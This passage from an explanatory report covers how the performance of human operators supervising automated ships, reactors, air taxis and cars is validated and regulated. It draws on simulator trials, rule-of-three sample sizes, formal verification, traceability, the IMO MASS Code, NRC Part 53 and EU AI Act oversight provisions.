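| The concept of operations did not cover the shore operator's responsibilities | List the situations that require immediate intervention, and write procedures for them |
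| The notification appeared in a lower corner of the screen | Move it to the centre, and do not rely on the screen alone |
| The operator might misjudge which object the ferry had detected | Draw a box around the object |
| Nobody had planned what happens after the ferry drops anchor | Prepare a way to collect the passengers and resume service |

The first gap is unsurprising because the original plan put a safety operator on board and the organisers moved that person ashore for the exercise. But in only two hours, the workshop participants also identified hazards that an earlier hazard analysis had missed.

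A full CRIOP study usually lasts several days and covers several scenarios. This one took place online during the pandemic, so the participants saw screenshots instead of sitting at the simulator. Some had helped design the interface, which could have made them less critical of it. Hoem and her co-authors also acknowledge that people with time to reflect may describe actions they would not take in a real emergency.

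Hoem distinguishes assessments that improve a design from those that judge it against a target. The workshop could only help improve the design, because nobody had set acceptance criteria for a shore control centre. It produced a useful list of things to fix, but no estimate of how often an operator would deal with the log successfully.

### Testing whole crews in a simulator

The nuclear industry's integrated system validation tests the equipment, software, procedures and people together. US regulators use the method described in *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997). Testers assume that performance is unacceptable until the designer proves otherwise. They also judge each trial separately, because a good average can hide an unacceptable result.

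*Human Factors Engineering*, a review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how the company NuScale validated a control room for 12 small reactors. Before crews arrived, engineers verified that the room had every control and display the operators would need, and that these followed the design guidelines. NuScale had also tested its plan to use six licensed operators. In August 2016, two crews each completed three of the most demanding scenarios, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

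| Part of the later validation | What NuScale did |
|---|---|
| Participants | 22 people: nine formerly licensed commercial operators, eight other former commercial or Navy operators, and five engineers with no operating experience |
| Training | 9 weeks in the classroom and 10 in the simulator, but no practice on the test scenarios |
| Crews | Three, with at least two performing each scenario |
| Time criterion | Crews had to finish tasks that directly prevent core damage or a large release of radioactivity within 75% of the available time |
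| Other measures | Questionnaires on workload and situation awareness, and observers' notes |

Some of these measures were pass/fail, and NuScale had to resolve any failure before it could call the design validated. The others were diagnostic. If a crew reported a very high workload, for example, the testers interviewed the operators to find out whether the screens had made the task harder.

The crews did well on the two actions that mattered most for risk, never using more than 28% of the available time. One problem would have received the highest priority because crews had failed, but NuScale gave it a lower one after ruling out the interface as a cause. The NRC agreed and accepted NuScale's plan to prevent the failure from happening again. The lower priority is reasonable when judging a screen, but the failure still counts when judging the operator's role, because a crew that fails through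 poor training or teamwork has not done its job.

Operators also tend to perform better in simulators than in real work. O'Hara and colleagues point out that participants expect something to go wrong and face no conflict between safety and production. A remote ship operator in a test has no reason to worry that stopping the ship will delay 100 containers, unless the testers add a schedule and someone who complains about delays.

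### How many trials are enough

The NRC's staff doubted that two trials of each scenario could show how crews would perform in general. They eventually accepted two because NuScale's design depends so little on its operators. After any accident the plant is designed to withstand, automatic systems keep it safe for at least 72 hours without human action. This argument doesn't work for a ship whose operator has less than a minute to avoid a barge, because a design needs more trials when it relies more on the operator.

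The number of trials follows from a short calculation. If the operator's true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below some value, the designer needs enough trials that an operator with that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. For 30 trials without a failure, it gives 3 / 30, or 10%. The exact figure is 9.5%.

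| Successful trials, with no failures | Failure rate that the trials rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | Above 63% |
| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |

Thirty perfect trials are therefore just enough to support the 1-in-10 failure rate in the cargo ship's risk calculation. If one of the 30 fails, the limit rises to about 15%, and the designer needs 46 trials in total, with only that one failure, to get back below 10%. The approximation p ≈ 3 / n is less accurate for very small samples, so the first row uses the exact formula. The first row matches the minimum number of trials per action in NuScale's test, where all three crews performed each of six important control-room actions at least once.

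The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real operation. Ten operators who each complete three trials provide less information than 30 operators who complete one each, because someone who misunderstands the display will probably do so every time. Trials in clear weather also do not measure how well operators perform in fog.

Measuring how much time operators have left can reveal more than recording a pass or a fail. It is more reassuring if 30 operators all stop the ship with 20 seconds to spare than with 1 second to spare. But the times cannot rule out rare failures that aren't a matter of slowness, such as taking control of the wrong ship. The NRC's staff similarly noted that a small test is unlikely to reveal cases in which operators take a wrong action, as opposed to omitting a necessary one.

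*Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* argues that a series of evaluations during the design gives more complete evidence of safety than a single validation at the end. Early tests probably do find more problems, while designers can still fix them cheaply. But successes in those tests can't simply be added to the 30, because each fix changes the system that the operators are using.

### Proving properties of a pilot and software

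Formal verification avoids the sampling problem for software by checking every behaviour that a mathematical model allows. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) applies it to an air taxi with a human pilot and a software copilot. In one of the paper's two scenarios, tall buildings disrupt the satellite positioning. The copilot detects that the satellite position doesn't match the readings from two other position sensors and recommends switching to one of them, and the pilot agrees or disagrees.

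The first of two completed proofs shows that if the pilot and the copilot each meet their requirements, the team has nine desired properties. One of these is that the aircraft keeps using its current sensor if the pilot disagrees that the sensor is unreliable. The second proof, which used a different program, checked that the copilot's software behaves as required. There is no equivalent proof that the pilot behaves as required.

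The main requirement on the pilot is to answer every sensor warning by the model's next time step, so the modelled pilot can't be late, busy or silent. One of the nine properties, that the pilot responds to these warnings, is true only because the model assumes it. The pilot can still give the wrong answer. If the pilot insists that a faulty sensor is reliable, the aircraft continues to use it, and all nine properties still hold. The proof therefore guarantees that the aircraft follows the pilot's decision, but not that its estimate of its position is correct.

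Bhattacharyya and colleagues put "requirements" in quotation marks when they apply the word to the pilot, and leave late and missing responses to future work. They suggest testing the assumptions with people in a simulator and using the interface to enforce some of them, for example by greying out the "abort landing" option when the aircraft is not landing. The process still uncovered nine errors, including five in the copilot's design, two in the translation between programs, and one each in the requirements for the copilot and the pilot.

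A more realistic model of the pilot would be difficult to build. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) lists workload, trust, boredom and complacency among the hidden states that affect how people perform. Researchers understand these states in general terms but find them hard to define precisely or measure directly.

Formal models can still show that a role is impossible. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) require an operator's knowledge to be true and sufficient for recognising when the system is misbehaving. They assume that the operator reads and understands every display correctly. If this ideal operator could not detect a fault, a real one could not be expected to. On the cargo ship, for example, an operator with only one speed reading cannot tell a false reading of 4 knots from a true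 one, however well trained they are.

Another option is to prove properties that hold whatever the operator does. One example is the cargo ship's goal that either the operator or the fallback is in control within 30 seconds of an alarm. The proof needs no assumptions about the operator's attention or workload, but it doesn't cover an operator who takes control on time and then steers into the barge. Simulator trials are still necessary to check for that kind of error.

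### Tracing goals to tests

The air taxi's two proofs did not fit together exactly. In the first model, the copilot checks that another sensor is reliable before recommending it. The software had neither this check nor a concept of a "recommended" sensor, because the team had developed the model and the software in parallel. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found the missing check when they tried to match each requirement in the model to a property of the software.

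Traceability means keeping a record of these links, from each goal through its requirements to the tests and their results. For the cargo ship, one chain might look like this:

| Link | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Operational goal | The ship reaches its berth without harming people, ships or the quay |
| Functional goal | The ship stops before any obstacle in the channel |
| Equipment requirement | INT-1: After the operator presses "take control", the ship follows the joystick within 2 seconds |
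| Verification test | Engineers press the button in every operating mode and time the response |
| Operator's role | Stop the ship when the navigation system cannot classify an obstacle |
| Validation test | 30 operators each meet one unexpected barge after an uneventful hour, during a call from the harbour master |
| Assumptions | The operator has no other ship in harbour, and fails no more than 1 time in 10 |

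Designers should be able to trace each goal down to a test and each control back to a goal, so that they can find goals that nobody has tested and controls that serve no purpose. NuScale's engineers recorded a discrepancy whenever a task lacked a control or a control had no task.

The chain also shows which tests to repeat after a change. If the company gives the operator a second ship in harbour, the button test is still valid but the 30 simulator trials are not. Without a written record that the trials assumed one ship, someone could easily keep citing the old result. NuScale's general rule was to check each correction with the same method that had revealed the problem, so a correction for a fault found in a crew scenario would be checked in another, similar scenario.

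### Recent tests of remote operation

Remote shipping does not yet have an equivalent of the nuclear industry's procedure. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) calls for robust test methods and standard assessments, particularly for comparing the situation awareness of remote operators with that of navigators on board.

Most of the recent tests are small or cover only part of the role. In a trial for *Foundation models on the bridge*, five participants ashore took over a real research vessel in a Norwegian harbour. They played a captain responsible for 10 ferries, one of which had a problem. The trial was meant to inform the design, and five people are too few to validate that design. Even five successes out of five would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. A test of the whole role would also require the captain to attend to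 the other nine ferries.

*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) had a larger sample. Sixty seafarers kept watch in a full bridge simulator, where researchers tested whether they could recognise and diagnose the failure of a sophisticated autopilot. The task is close to a remote operator's, but the participants did it on a simulated bridge rather than in a remote operations centre. The study also compared training packages and ranks, which leaves fewer people in each group. In Japan, *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Kato, 2026) used a simulated remote operations centre to examine what operators must be able to do to avoid collisions when monitoring one ship.

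Air traffic control has a longer history of such research but a similar gap. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* found that most studies of controllers' alertness took place in simulators. Four used data from real shifts or realistic conditions, and none produced a predictive model validated on live operational data.

Massterly, a Norwegian company that operates autonomous ships, has been expanding the shore operator's role in stages. According to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, in July 2025 the company received approval to operate one vessel from shore, in October 2025 it received approval for two per operator, and in February 2026 it began a three-vessel trial. On the first three-vessel shift, the operator ashore worked with crews still on the ships' bridges.

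Keeping a crew on board lets a company discover what the shore operator misses before anyone gets hurt. But the company has to record every time the crew acted before the shore operator did. Without that record, the company can't tell whether a year without accidents was due only to the crew's skill.

### Learning from operation

The NRC expects nuclear plants to monitor human performance for as long as the plants operate. A remote operations centre could do the same by recording, for each alarm, how long the operator took to respond, how many other ships needed attention, and who or what resolved the problem. If the ship entered its fallback state because nobody answered, the operator failed, even though no accident followed. Participants in Hoem's workshop noticed that the ferry had no system for reporting such events, including near-accidents that an operator had prevented.

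The company can then compare the records with its assumptions. Suppose it assumed that operators would respond too late to 1 in 10 alarms, but they respond too late to 5 of the first 20. If the assumed rate were correct, a result at least this bad would happen only about 4% of the time, so the assumption is probably too optimistic. The company should put the higher rate into its risk calculation and identify the requirements that depend on it. It might lower the ship's speed to give operators more time, or assign each operator fewer ships, and then repeat the simulator trials.

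Most operating records cover easy cases. A centre with 20 alarms a year would take 15 years to record 300, and few of those would involve a barge in the channel. Rare emergencies therefore still require simulator trials, but the records can show whether operators on an ordinary shift are as quick and attentive as the people in the trials.

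## What regulators require of designers and operators

A company that has tested its remote operators must still persuade a regulator that the results are good enough. Most existing ship rules are of limited help because they assume a crew is on board. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, therefore based part of its MASS Code for autonomous ships on goals.

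A prescriptive rule specifies the means, such as a bridge window of a certain height so that a lookout can see the water ahead. A goal-based rule specifies the result, such as knowing what is around the ship. The designer can then choose a window, a camera or a technology that doesn't exist yet, but has to show that the choice works.

### From a goal to an expected performance

Part III of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* has nine chapters, on subjects such as navigation, remote operations and fire. Each starts with a goal, followed by functional requirements. Many of these requirements have expected performances, which describe in more detail what the design should do. The table goes from the chapter on remote operations down to the crewless cargo ship. The entries in its last two rows are illustrative.

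| Level | Entry | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Remote operation is safe and secure | IMO |
| Functional requirement | The transfer of operation is safe and secure | IMO |
| Expected performances | The transfer causes no loss of control; only one location has control at a time; displays ashore and on board show which one | IMO |
| Design requirement | PROP-1: If the operator releases the joystick before the navigation system has taken over, the ship slows to a stop and an alarm sounds ashore within 1 second | Designer |
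| Test | Engineers release the joystick early at several speeds and time the response | Designer, with the regulator's agreement |

The functional requirement mostly restates the goal with a narrower subject. The expected performances are more useful, because a reviewer can use them to reject a design that leaves the ship uncontrolled during a handover. But they don't mention that an operator might let go of the joystick too early, a possibility identified in the STPA. A designer who worked only from the code could miss it.

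Although the rules are called goal-based, a new design must meet all five expected performances for transferring control, except where the regulator confirms that part of the design already complies with other IMO rules. Designers can choose how to meet these performances, for instance with a selector switch or by having the navigation system confirm that it is ready before the joystick is disabled.

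### From a concept to a certificate

The regulator for a ship is normally the maritime authority of its flag state, the country where it is registered. The code sets out five approval steps, which may overlap:

| Step | Main documents | Example for the cargo ship |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of operations, high-level risk assessment | The harbour scenarios |
| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, task allocation summary, list of deviations from existing rules, test plan | The allocation table for controlling speed |
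| Testing and simulation | Test reports | Simulator trials with an unexpected barge |
| Final approval | Argument that the ship is as safe as a conventional one, and proposals for surveys and training | The links from each goal to its test results |
| Operation | Updated risk assessment if the assumptions change | A review when the operator takes on a second ship |

The process combines all three approaches to deriving requirements. The breakdown into functions and the allocation of tasks come from systems engineering, and a separate chapter covers risk assessment. In a footnote, IMO lists STPA and RBAT among the possible risk methods but requires neither.

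Interface design gets much less space. The section on human-centred design is a single sentence, which states that designers should consider the users' characteristics, competence, tasks and working environment. It does not require anyone to analyse the operator's work before choosing the sensors.

Two provisions elsewhere in the code are stronger. Remote operators should actively take part in validating the systems in real-case scenarios before certification, and the company should verify that the mitigations in its risk assessment work. If one of those mitigations is an operator taking over with the joystick, the company arguably has to test whether operators can do so in time. The code does not specify how many operators to test or what counts as success.

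Simulation should not replace full-scale tests. A flag state can issue a provisional certificate for a limited period and area so that the ship can operate with extra safeguards while testing continues. For the cargo ship, one safeguard could be a temporary crew on the bridge.

The ship and its remote operations centre need separate certificates, and the centre needs one for each ship it operates. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) objected in *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) that the draft certificate did not allow for one workstation connected to several ships. It also wanted the certified software version recorded, so that a surveyor could tell when an update requires a new inspection. The records attached to the adopted certificates have space for limits such as the number of control stations, but no separate field for the software version.

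### What the code requires of people

Under section 8.7, on human oversight, remote operators responsible for managing a ship should be able to interpret the information from its systems, supervise those systems and intervene if required. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. In the earlier example of a barge in the channel, the operator had 16 seconds to spare, and the code gives no way to decide whether that is ample.

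Operators should also be able to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". Nobody can meet this literally, since every takeover involves some risk. A designer could reasonably read it as a requirement to keep the risk tolerable, but a flag state might read it differently.

The navigation chapter is more specific about the override, which should be simple, independent of the navigation system, and able to give the operator control immediately. The cargo ship's joystick has its own backup controller, so it meets the independence condition. "Immediately" is harder to test. The earlier requirement INT-1 allows 2 seconds, but another flag state might accept 10, and the extra 8 seconds would use up half the operator's margin in the barge example.

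The master responsible for a ship may be ashore. Different masters can serve one at a time during a voyage if each has enough time to become familiar with the situation.

If there are "crew or persons on board", however, the master should be on board too. Read literally, this would require a master on the crewless ship whenever a harbour pilot or a technician boards, and even when the ship rescues someone from the water, although under the code's chapter on search and rescue, rescued people are expected to communicate with the centre ashore. IMO probably did not intend this, and a mandatory version of the code would need an exception.

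The chapter on manning requires each ship to have a document specifying the minimum staff it needs, on board or ashore, taking fatigue and emergencies into account. It sets no maximum number of ships per operator, but a centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping, approved by every flag state involved. Without this plan, a flag state reviewing one ship at a time could approve a workload that is reasonable for that ship but impossible in combination with the others.

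Watchkeeping duties should be designed "to maintain operational attentiveness". This addresses the difficulty of watching a screen on which little happens, but leaves the company to work out how. The provisions on alerts are more concrete. Where practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert, and an operator with several ships should be able to pass one ship's alerts to another workstation.

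Remote operators should be at least as qualified as the international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) requires. This ensures that they know the collision rules and how ships behave, and probably keeps many of the new jobs open to seafarers. The qualification is weaker evidence that they can supervise automation, since experienced navigators had no overall advantage in Veitch and colleagues' simulator experiment.

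### The road to a mandatory code

The code applies to cargo ships, with a lower limit of 500 gross tonnage according to the U.S. Coast Guard. It covers individual autonomous or remote functions even if a crew handles everything else. It is voluntary and uses "should" throughout.

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Start work on a framework for an "experience-building phase", in which IMO collects information from ships using the code |
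| 2028 | Develop the mandatory code |
| By 1 July 2030 | Adopt it |
| 1 January 2032 | Bring it into force |

Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) gives these dates. Several delegations considered them unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The committee kept 2030 as the target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit the date.

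In May 2026, the working group ran out of time to discuss how the experience-building phase should work. The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so it had made no further decisions as of 5 December. At that session, delegates are due to work on the framework, a reporting template and a data repository.

Much of the unfinished work concerns people. IMO postponed a Saudi proposal on interaction between humans and automation to the experience-building phase. During that phase, it also plans to write guidance on training remote operators, with mandatory standards to follow later. The adopted code lets flag states treat a remote operations centre as an extension of the ship's bridge, although one delegation argued that nobody yet has enough experience to decide whether it should count as one.

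The rules may become mandatory before this experience is available. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*, IMO does not have to complete the experience-building phase before it adopts the mandatory code. Operating data contain little information about rare emergencies, so IMO would learn more if companies also reported their simulator trials and near-accidents.

### How other regulators treat the operator

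In the United States, nuclear designers can use Part 53, a new set of NRC licensing rules that took effect on 29 April 2026. Companies can still apply under the older rules. Part 53 includes a functional requirements analysis and a function allocation, which may assign a function to the plant's physical design as well as to people or automation.

Designers must define functional criteria for each design feature that they rely on for safety. According to the text of the rule on CustomsMobile, they must then demonstrate that the feature meets its criteria through analysis, tests, operating experience or a combination of these. As with the MASS Code, the designer proposes how to achieve the aim that the regulator sets.

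The two regimes differ in how they treat designs that need their operators less. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that Part 53 creates a category of plants that can meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to deal with the accidents in their safety analysis. Operators at these plants work under a general licence, which, according to NRC's *Part 53*, takes effect without any application or any document issued to a particular person.

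Under the MASS Code's provisions on oversight, operators would have to be ready to take over at any time, even if the ship could always stop by itself. Part 53 is more consistent on this point because it matches the demands on people to how much the design relies on them. But its approach depends on whether the analysis covered the accidents that matter, and a human supervisor is most useful in accidents the analysis missed. Keeping a supervisor is reasonable if someone checks that the person can still help.

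Rules for automated cars are more precise about the person who takes over. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to check continuously that the driver is available. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the car must give a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must prompt the driver to take over. These checks are a testable version of "able and prepared", although a driver can blink and move without knowing what is on the road.

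Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated driving or approve manoeuvres remotely. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must put itself into a minimal-risk condition. Under the MASS Code, by contrast, the operator's override should work immediately. Part of the reason may be that a car can usually stop safely within seconds, whereas a ship that does not carry out an order may still be heading for the quay.

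Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to many kinds of high-risk AI, including safety components in the electricity supply. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system should be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret and reject its output, and stop it safely. Article 14 also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is a weak remedy because people who know about the bias can still become complacent.

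The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 does not apply directly to marine equipment or cars, which have their own EU safety laws, but the EU must take the article into account when updating those laws.

| Rules | What the operator must be able to do | What happens if the operator does not act |
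|---|---|---|
| MASS Code | Supervise and take over at any time | The ship enters a fallback state if it leaves its operational envelope |
| Part 53, plants that do not rely on human action | Run the plant, but not rescue it from the accidents analysed | The design keeps the plant safe |
| UN Regulation 157 | Take over when the car asks | The car brings itself to a stop, normally after at least 10 seconds |
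| German Road Traffic Act | Approve manoeuvres or switch off the automated driving | The vehicle puts itself into a minimal-risk condition |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, reject and stop | No general rule |

### Flexibility and vagueness

Regulators and companies tend to favour flexible rules because technology changes faster than regulations. In the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said Part 53 removes "friction" left over from rules for the reactors of the 1960s and 1970s. One Sea, an association of companies that develop autonomous ships, wants the IMO to keep to strict deadlines and use the experience-building phase to identify barriers to new technology.

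Kei (2026), a vice president of ABS, a company that certifies ships, writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry's attention is shifting from fully unmanned ships to supervised ones that still rely on people. If he is right, the code's provisions on operators will matter for most autonomous ships, but they are among its vaguest.

Some governments were less satisfied with the draft code. According to IMO, the Cook Islands' delegation said it gave too little consideration to the human element, and asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for large numbers of seafarers, particularly those from developing countries. Better requirements for remote operators would not secure that transition, because a well-designed centre may still employ far fewer people than the crews it replaces. Another state stressed its right to regulate autonomous ships entering its waters, so the cargo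 ship may need more than its certificate to enter port Y.

A goal-based rule shifts work from the people who write rules to the people who review designs. Any surveyor can measure a window, but it takes specialists in software, human factors and risk to judge whether a camera and an operator ashore are together as good as a lookout. Several delegations pointed out that many developing countries lack this expertise. Their regulators may have to rely on the company's own analysis or on a classification society, and a company could choose to register its ship where the review is least demanding.

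Approvals can be specific even when the rules are worded vaguely. Under the MASS Code, the company and the flag state should agree on evaluation criteria for each ship, which can include numbers. Part 53 works similarly. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* says the rule does not prescribe accident scenarios in advance, and Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reports that applicants are expected to provide more rigorous analysis in return. The weakness is that each agreement may be different. If IMO published anonymised criteria from approved ships, other regulators could see what "immediately" has meant in practice.

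### Oversight on paper

A company could satisfy much of section 8.7 with documents showing that the operator has a certificate, a screen, a joystick and a job description that requires constant supervision. The company in the Tempe crash had similar arrangements, but its operator still looked away from the road.

The problem is that section 8.7 describes what operators should be able to do, while safety depends on what they actually do. A flag state can reduce this gap by asking for evidence of performance as well as documents:

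| Wording in the code | Evidence on paper | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|
| "able and prepared to take over" | Job description and certificate | Unannounced simulator faults, with the operator's usual number of ships |
| "ample time" | A 30-second limit in the concept of operations | Operators' response times, including the slowest |
| "operational attentiveness" | A ban on phones | The share of silent faults that operators notice late in a shift |

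The code gives regulators some ways to get this evidence. Ships and centres should log enough data to reconstruct what happened, including remote operations, and make it available to the flag state on request. Annual surveys may include an inspection of operating records.

However, the data need only be kept for 30 days. A centre with 20 alarms a year would have fewer than two in an average 30-day period, far too few to show whether its operators respond in time. The code also allows the flag state to attach conditions to its approval, so it could add one such as this:

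*REG-1: The company shall keep a record of every alarm that required an operator, including the response time and the number of other ships the operator was supervising, for as long as the ship is in service, and shall compare these records with the assumptions in its risk assessment before each annual survey.*
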